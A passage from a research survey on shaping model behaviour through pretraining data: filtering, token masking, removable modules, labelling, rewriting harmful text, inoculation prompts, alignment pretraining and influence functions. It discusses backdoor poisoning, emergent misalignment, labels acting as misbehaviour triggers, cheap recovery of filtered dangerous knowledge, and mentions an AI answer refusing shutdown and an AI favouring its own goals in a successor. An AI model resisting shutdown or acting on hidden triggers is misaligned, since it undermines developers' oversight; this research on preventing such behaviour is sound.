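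O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to make the models even less useful on the subject. They had a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into midtraining. It didn't work, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. So a developer can't assume that training a model on false documents about a subject will leave it as ignorant as training it on none.

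### Dropping words instead of pages

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

One approach is to filter individual tokens. Suppose a page on bicycle repair includes two sentences about treating a grazed knee. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, but a token filter can remove just those two sentences. Fragments this small can matter, since OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

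There are two ways to drop a token. In the first, loss masking, the token stays in the text but doesn't count towards the model's error:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is zero if the filter flagged that token and one otherwise. Training never rewards the model for predicting the word "infection", but the word stays in the input when the model predicts the words that follow, so the model may still learn something about its meaning. The second method, removal, also replaces each flagged token with a blank marker. This keeps the word out of the input, but the model has to learn from text with gaps.

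To find the medical tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that Wang and colleagues used to study misaligned models. They identified features of an existing model that respond to medical text, labelled the tokens that activated them, and trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a pathogen or to malicious software.

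In the largest models, removing tokens worked far better than removing documents. After token removal, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. After document removal, it did as well as one trained with about a 30th. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models at biology, but just as well in other subjects.

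A model ignorant of a subject may still answer questions about it. One filtered model replied to a health question with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The researchers therefore trained the models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. Leaving the subject out of the data did not necessarily make this harder to teach. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

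Rathi and Radford suggest that to refuse, the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That doesn't require understanding what is dangerous. It also limits the model, which was worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have it discuss one and refuse the other.

### Missed labels and removable parts

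Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. When Rathi and Radford deliberately reversed some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes nearly all the unwanted text and a good deal of other text. Losing the other text hurt large models less, but the most aggressive filters lowered performance on everything.

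Shilov and colleagues tried a method that tolerates missed labels. They don't discard the unwanted text. They reserve a small part of the network for it, and delete that part after training. Training follows a different rule for each kind of document:

- A document labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved part.
- A document labelled as safe changes only the rest of the network, with the reserved part switched off.
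- An unlabelled document can change everything.

The method relies on the reserved part of the model doing most of the learning from unlabelled text about the unwanted subject. This happens because once that part has become good at the subject, the model mainly uses it to process any further text about it. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted subject, the team left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on a million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

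Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It was better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but worse than the weakly filtered one. It needed about 5% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

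In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. When they labelled only half of the training data, models trained on filtered data were as good at the excluded subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The figure was 60% for models with modules deleted, which is better but still far from ignorance.

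A developer could also keep the modules and switch them on only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This would take one training run instead of several. But the method can't cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a useful one if the two overlap heavily, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation. Nobody seems to have used the method to isolate a subject in a very large model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but these dealt with unwanted behaviours in later training.

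### How quickly the subject comes back

Several teams have measured how much text on the missing subject a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, and their results differ greatly.

| Study | Parameters | How the model was kept ignorant | Test of recovery | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filter | Biology questions | Up to about 300 million |
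| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Weak document filter | Loss on biology articles | 85 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Strict document filter | Loss on biology articles | 92 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Reserved part deleted | Loss on biology articles | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Document filter | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million |
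| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Filter and active suppression | Loss on medical papers | 2.1 million |

The last two rows come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Its filtered model recovered after only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The model probably didn't learn medicine from so little text. Medical papers have a distinctive style, and a model trained on web pages can quickly lower its loss on them by learning that style. Wikipedia's biology articles are written much like its other articles, so Shilov and colleagues' models had less to gain from learning style. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the training settings that would bring the subject back fastest, as a competent attacker would.

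The paper's own method uses the removed documents as negative examples. Every 50 training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the amount of text needed for recovery about twentyfold and barely affected performance on general text. The method is promising, but two million tokens is still very little text for recovery, and the method only works on documents the developer has already found.

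The effect of filtering does not always last much longer than that of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovering the knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, though it took 13 times as many after token removal. The large advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering may therefore depend on their test.

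### A protein model without viruses

Filtering is already a common safeguard for models that learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Maiwald and colleagues tested it on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn to fill in missing parts of proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the data. Labels were much less of a problem than they are for web text, because a public database records which organism each protein comes from.

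The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins was larger in bigger models. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

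Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even in the largest model. Training on permitted data alone also recovered part of the ability to predict mutations. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the expense of obtaining data would do little to prevent this kind of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They trained only one model of each kind, and their tests measure prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

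### Larger models

The effect of filtering grew with model size in the studies of medicine and proteins. Roland and colleagues found the same for their four subjects, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model gets most of its skill on any subject from general knowledge of language, which filtering doesn't remove. A larger model also learns the details of the subject, which a filtered model can't learn from other text.

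This is encouraging, but it shows only a widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models, not that filtered models become more ignorant as they grow or that their ignorance lasts longer. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the text needed to undo document filtering fell from 130,000 tokens in the smallest model to 100,000 in the largest, although the largest had trained on about nine times as much data. In the protein models, by contrast, recovery took a growing share of the original training.

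The largest of these filtered models has 6.9 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models good enough to learn from the few examples that a filter misses. The number of missed examples also grows with the corpus. If 0.1% of a 15.1-trillion-token corpus dealt with a forbidden subject, a filter with 98% recall would miss about 300 million of those tokens, as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to reteach the subject. The missed tokens would probably have less effect scattered through a whole training run, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

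### Supplying the missing text

A user can also give the model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when shown summaries containing the answers. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up, stopped the models from using the summaries. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and summaries together. A chatbot with web search could find such text by itself, but the researchers point out that a person who can search could find it too, so the model may add little.

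The missing knowledge may also be spread across permitted documents. A filter looks for text about a subject, but Rathi and Radford note that other text can improve a model's ability in that subject without stating anything forbidden. The protein models' partial recovery on permitted data is one example. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered facts, and these suggest that language models can do something similar.

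### What developers disclose

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Roland and colleagues cite an experiment that Anthropic researchers published that month as evidence that filtering is highly effective against information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

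Developers of biological models have excluded more specific subjects. Evo 2, a DNA model published in *Nature* in 2026, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, according to Maiwald and colleagues. ESM3-open, a protein model published in 2025, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. Outside researchers found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes could improve some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit.

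## Should bad text be removed, labelled or outweighed?

A developer who wants a model to know about bad advice without repeating it can keep the advice in the training data and limit its effect by labelling it, rewriting it, or adding enough good text to outweigh it.

### A dose of 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text, such as insults and threats, is worth keeping. They trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web dataset, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. An automatic scorer then rated the toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

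| What the team did after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Trained it on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Also trained it on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The base model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model. Steering, which had the largest effect, shifts a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxic text. Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest toxicity in the table but raised its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model had the lower loss (2.65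 against 2.88) and was less toxic on these prompts, but it was more toxic on a second set of prompts (20.1 against 13.3).

With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan posts increased to 10%, then began to rise again. With the two kinds of further training, toxicity was lowest at 15%. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions of internal activity, so some concepts overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length one, its entanglement is

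E_i = the largest |v_i · v_j| for any other concept j

which is zero if the concept overlaps with nothing and one if it shares its direction with another. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the team added examples of them. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity may overlap with its direction for something harmless, and suppressing one suppresses both. The evidence from the billion-parameter models is thinner. Simple classifiers that read the internal activity were only about one percentage point better, on average, at recognising toxic text in a model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the clean one.

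All of this requires the developer to know what to suppress. Toxicity is easy to recognise, so a developer can collect examples and steer against them, but nobody can do that for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Markers for good and bad sentences

Labels let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had an automatic classifier score every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of training text for toxicity, then put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. An ordinary model learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

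P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad)

A model trained on text marked "good" or "bad" learns a separate probability distribution for each marker. The developer then starts every prompt with the "good" marker so that the model generates text only from the "good" distribution.

In models with 124 million parameters, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The team also tried to stop models from writing personal information, such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Removing the bad documents was usually about as effective at preventing unwanted output, but on these two tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tested.

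A labeller makes the same mistakes as a filter, but its mistakes do less harm. Suppose 10% of sentences are bad, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. Whether the developer filters or labels, about 1.2% of the sentences that pass as good are bad. But filtering also discards good sentences that make up 4.5% of the corpus, whereas a model trained with labels still learns from them.

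Labels worked best when the model had them from the start. On personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 when the team introduced them halfway through, and 0.0023 when they came only in the last tenth. When another model searched for prompts that would make even the best models produce bad output, it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds.

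### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined a warning marker with rewriting, in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. They graded web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated them according to the grade:

- A language model rewrote pages graded 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. A bare web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
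- Pages graded 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and gives a reason.
- The model also turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong, which the team calls moral education.
- In the harmful passages themselves, the team inserted a warning marker at random points, about one for every 20 tokens.

The warning marker affects the finished model's output through a special search. At each step, the search considers several possible continuations, discards the half with the highest predicted probability of being followed by the marker, and picks the most probable of the rest.

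The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages graded 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers and the search | 8.4% |

The team took these measurements after two further stages of training. They first turned every model into an assistant, using examples that included refusals, after which all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, which undid much of the ordinary model's caution but had little effect on the model with the full treatment.

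Moral education lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting, 8.5 for refusals and 11.6 for the markers and search, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. The team added the parts in a single order, so we can't tell how much each would achieve alone. The markers had to be included from pretraining, because attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when the team added them only in fine-tuning. Part of the protection depends on the search, which anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model could switch off.

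Removing all the unsafe text made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues think that a model that never sees harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's trouble teaching a document-filtered model to refuse medical questions. The increase in compliance doesn't contradict the case for filtering out dangerous biology, because these tests measured whether a model complies, and a model that knows nothing about a weapon can comply without being much help.

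A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, confirmed that models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any post-training. The best time to introduce the rewritten text and refusals depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary generation, base models were safest when they trained on safe text alone for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining. With the special search, it was best to introduce both from the beginning. Starting early didn't reduce general ability.

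### Labels on fine-tuning data

Developers can also label bad examples in fine-tuning by changing the prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using training answers that contained code written to pass the supplied tests and fail on anything else. They changed the prompts to ask for such code, so the model could learn to write it on request and was less likely to write it otherwise.

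However, the label can become a trigger for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when an instruction resembled the training instruction in form, even if it meant the opposite. They also retested a reassuring control from the first experiments on emergent misalignment, in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on that data did misbehave when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model being trained had written the answers itself or when the answers included reasoning.

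O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried a label that had no earlier meaning. They added a new "quarantine" token to a model with 120 billion parameters and midtrained it on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in quarantine but behave normally elsewhere. Then they fine-tuned it on harmful advice about money, health and extreme sports, with the token in every prompt. Without the token, the model gave harmful advice on such subjects 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the special midtraining. The specially midtrained model still picked up harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German. But the method did no better than inoculation prompting and did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the training prompts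 also brought back some of the bad behaviour.

A plain warning is weaker still. *Believe It or Not* added a warning to the top of false training documents saying that their content was false. When asked, the model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but the warnings reduced its belief only in glaringly false claims. Advice to oil squeaking brakes sounds plausible, so a warning at the top of the hobbyist's page might do little. Korbak and colleagues labelled every sentence and also used the "good" marker whenever the model generated text, which may be why their labels worked so much better.

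### Stories about well-behaved AI

Outweighing means keeping the bad text and adding good text on the same subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied this to training text about AI. Much of that text describes systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate those systems.

Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or malevolent machines, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other pages. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the data, such as news articles, research papers and stories. The AI behaved badly under pressure in the third model's synthetic documents and behaved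 well in the fourth's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

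| Training data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The experiment gives strong evidence that good examples can create a preference for good options, but weaker evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models prefer bad ones. Each question has two options, which the team presented in both orders, so a model with no preference would choose the bad option half the time. Two of the models were close to that rate, at 45% and 51%.

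All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, while the one trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest, as Li, Chen and colleagues do, that plenty of early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to remove later. Timing seems to matter, because bad examples added late in training could have a lasting effect.

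The models may have improved because the added text resembled the test. For each of the 2,671 questions, it included about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. Bad choices fell just as sharply on the held-out questions, which is partial evidence against this explanation. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about the same kinds of risk. A model could do well on both by learning that an AI in a story picks the cautious option. That may be useful to learn, but the results don't show how a model would act during a long task with real tools, which these models were too weak to attempt. The good examples also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment.

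The method lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by only two to four percentage points. Adding just 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many from the start. After post-training, the rates of bad choices were 15.2% with the late addition and 13.2% with the larger, earlier one.

### Removal and outweighing compared

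We can compare the remedies with the simple formula for conflicting documents, in which k bad pages and m good ones lead a model to give the bad answer with probability k/(k + m). A filter with recall r leaves k(1 − r) bad pages, and

k(1 − r) / (k(1 − r) + m) = k / (k + m/(1 − r))

so removing 90% of the bad pages has the same effect as having ten times as many good ones. Suppose 200 pages recommend oil for squeaking brakes and 100 warn against it. The model recommends oil 67% of the time. Removing 180 of the bad pages lowers this to 17%, and so does adding 900 good ones.

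Rewriting a bad page as a warning lowers the rate more than removing it, because it also adds a good page. Removing 100 of the 200 bad pages lowers the rate to 50%, while turning the same 100 into warnings lowers it to 33%. But the rewriter has to know the right answer. When Graf and colleagues had a model only paraphrase planted claims, about two thirds of the claims remained.

For ordinary errors, outweighing bad text is often easier than removing or labelling it. A developer who wants to add good pages about brakes only has to know that an error is common, whereas a filter has to distinguish good pages from bad ones. Outweighing doesn't help with unnoticed mistakes, because nobody will write pages to correct them.

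None of these remedies works well against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, because good text almost never contains the trigger. A filter would help only if it left fewer poisoned pages than the model needs to learn the backdoor.

### Learning which sources are reliable

All of these methods require somebody to decide which text is good. A model might instead learn from the data which sources tend to be right. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions that showed which outlet was right. The team then asked the model about the other 20.

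| How often TechNews had been right | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned to favour the outlet with the better record, even on chatbots for which it had no other evidence. But this test only required the model to recall a description. When the team asked models to behave as the reliable source had described, early results were inconclusive.

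Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's record also affects what a model later learns from it. They gave famous people random code names and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about those people. Other documents claimed to identify the person behind each code name, and each began with one of two tags made of random letters. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did.

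In a second stage, the model trained on statements about new code names, without any questions. This time the statements were true whichever tag they had, but the model later answered questions better about people whose statements had the reliable tag. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each kind of document. It may have come to treat the tags roughly as "the following is true" and "the following is false". The difference was small but grew with model size, and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. In one test, a tag the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one, and the researchers can't explain why.

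### Training with web addresses

A model can learn a website's track record only if its training data shows which pages came from that site, and the usual pipeline leaves this out. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. On average over ten benchmarks, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

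Users could also steer the model by starting the prompt with a web address. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with a trivia website's address and 53.6% with 4chan's. Wikipedia's address made toxic output much less likely. Scrambled codes also worked in place of addresses during training, which suggests that the main benefit comes from showing the model which pages belong together.

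There is less evidence that including web addresses in the training data makes a model more accurate. Adding them raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 35.2 to 38.5, but choosing the training data more strictly or training on 50% more data raised it to 37.8. The team trained only one model for each comparison. None of these studies measured whether a model trained with addresses repeats fewer mistakes from unreliable sites.

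*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full URLs matched one trained on 100 billion without them, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. In experiments with artificial languages, however, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text when the prompt was short. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that the models trained with source labels so far are small and lack modern post-training. It also found that every model tested was far from perfect at weighing the reliability of sources in its prompt.

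### Forged labels and hijacked sites

The more a model relies on a label, the more an attacker gains by forging it. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They marked the right option "Reward: 5" and the others "Reward: 0", and every training answer was correct. When they moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word had the same effect, and telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference.

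An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the models still gave the right answer 72% to 78% of the time when there were no notes. How often they followed a misplaced note depended on how reliable the note had been in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced note 5.3% of the time if the note had been right for half of the training questions, and 94.6% of the time if it had always been right. Merely claiming that a source is reliable can have a similar effect on some models without special training. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma followed 1.3% of wrong hints when the prompt described their source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% when the stated reliability was 90%.

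A developer can make forgery harder by using a reserved token as the label and deleting anything that looks like it from web pages and users' messages. If the label is a web address, a page's author can't simply type a better one, because the crawler records it. But Gao and colleagues also improved their model's scores with invented addresses, such as one for a fact quiz. The model evidently responded to how the name sounded, and anyone can register a domain with a trustworthy-sounding name.

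Attackers don't need to forge an address if they can publish on a trusted site. They can leave a comment, buy a lapsed domain, or edit Wikipedia just before someone copies it. In one version of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the good tag was usually but not always right. When it was reliable enough, false statements with the good tag affected the model's answers more than true statements with the bad tag.

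Weighing sources sensibly will unavoidably give false claims on reliable sites some extra influence. Suppose one site is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and others are right 60% of the time. A single claim from the good site supports odds of 19 to 1 for its answer, and each independent page from the others supports odds of 1.5 to 1. Since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ about 26, it takes eight ordinary pages to outweigh one false claim on the good site. A site's reputation should therefore cover only what its own authors wrote. Labelling comments separately from articles would prevent the easiest attacks that exploit a site's reputation, but not the hijacking of a domain.

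### A remedy for each kind of source

Useless text is the best candidate for removal, as long as the developer has more text than it has the computing power to train on. When good text is scarce, it makes more sense to keep doubtful pages and label each with its web address. These labels may help as much as the marker on useful text did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

For incompetent sources, labelling and outweighing are better than removal, because the model still learns about the mistake. Labelling pages with their web addresses may help with errors that nobody has noticed, if a site is wrong often enough for the model to learn that it is unreliable. Once someone has noticed an error, the developer can add correct pages or rewrite the wrong ones.

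How a developer should treat a malicious source depends on the source's aim. If a propaganda network's sites are known, a developer can remove them and add accurate text on the subjects they cover. Openly abusive or dangerous pages can be useful if they are rewritten or labelled, because a model has to recognise such material to refuse it. Developers should remove documents suspected of planting a backdoor, along with everything else from the same source, because the poisoned documents teach the model nothing it needs.

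## Can a bad source be traced and undone after training?

A developer often finds out about a bad source only when the finished model does something odd. By then, training has blended the effects of billions of documents, and the developer has to work out which of them caused the behavior.

The ideal test is to retrain the model without the suspect source, which may be practical if there is only one suspect. Without a suspect, a developer would have to retrain once for every candidate, and the final Olmo 3 pretraining mix has 3.15 billion web documents. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by today's standards. Averaging over 50 random starting points took 2,550 training runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its estimates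 by retraining.

### Estimating the effect of one document

Researchers therefore try to use a model they already have to estimate what retraining would produce. The classical tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the derivation.

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over N documents. Suppose we give one document z a little extra weight w, so that training minimises

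average loss + w × loss(z)

The gradient of loss(z), written g_z, is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so the extra weight pushes the parameters the opposite way. The rest of the data resists. The curvature matrix H measures this resistance, because it describes how quickly the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The parameters settle where the push and the resistance balance:

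H × shift = −w g_z, so shift = −w H⁻¹ g_z

If g_b is the gradient of some behaviour b, then b changes by about g_b · shift. Deleting a document takes away its weight of 1/N, so w = −1/N and

change in b ≈ (1/N) g_b · H⁻¹ g_z

In practice, b is usually the loss on an example of the behaviour, such as an answer that recommends oil for squeaking brakes. A document has a large influence on that answer if it pushes the parameters in a direction that affects the answer and that the other documents constrain only weakly.

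We can check the formula on an average. Take 100 numbers with a mean of 5, one of which is 105. The mean is the value θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², so H is 1 and the gradient on 105 is 5 − 105 = −100. The formula predicts that deleting 105 will change the mean by −100/100 = −1.00. The true change is −1.01, since the other 99 numbers add up to 395 and average 3.99. The formula is slightly off because it doesn't account for each remaining number counting for a little more after the deletion. This error grows with the size of the deletion. If the mean is still 5 but 20 of the 100 numbers are 105, the predicted change from deleting all 20 is −20, and the true change is −25.

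Neural networks don't meet the assumptions behind the formula. They rarely have a single best setting of their parameters, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. H is also enormous, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters.

Grosse and colleagues found an approximation to H that takes little compute, and applied influence functions to language models of up to that size. The previous record was 300 million parameters. In one test, they looked for the training passages that had most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passages included a scene from a novel with a lonely computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

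These results are suggestive, but the team could search only a fraction of the training data and studied only pretrained models. They also checked their estimates against a substitute for retraining, in which the model stays close to its final state. They did not settle how well this substitute matches actual retraining, and earlier researchers had found that the two often differ.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

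In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a whole pretraining set for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned. The set contained 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Retraining the model was impractical here too, so they gave the finished model one more training step on each passage they found and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

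Passages with high influence scores raised the probability most, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages only strengthened a useful guess, for instance by making a name or a type of answer more familiar. In larger models, more of the influential passages also stated the fact.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by retraining GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that had a certain grammatical pattern, or that linked the two names in a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences were very probably responsible for the correct answers. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed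 set.

The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for sentences with words like "himself", which a keyword search found every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. If the same happened with brakes, the top of the list would be full of pages that mention brake pads or oil without recommending the combination, and deleting them would mostly remove good text.

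Removing the sentences that linked the names also had surprisingly little effect, lowering accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter will have missed some sentences, and a model can guess some answers from related facts. So even a complete list of the pages that make a claim may not include everything that leads a model to repeat it.

### Working backwards through a training run

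The best-tested method so far, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), takes a lot of computation but is much more accurate. It avoids approximating H by calculating how the whole training run depends on each document's weight. Every random choice is fixed, so the method estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data. The calculation works backwards through the training steps from the finished model. At each step, it finds how much the final behaviour depends on the documents in that batch and how much on the state of the model before the batch. Each document's score is the sum of its contributions.

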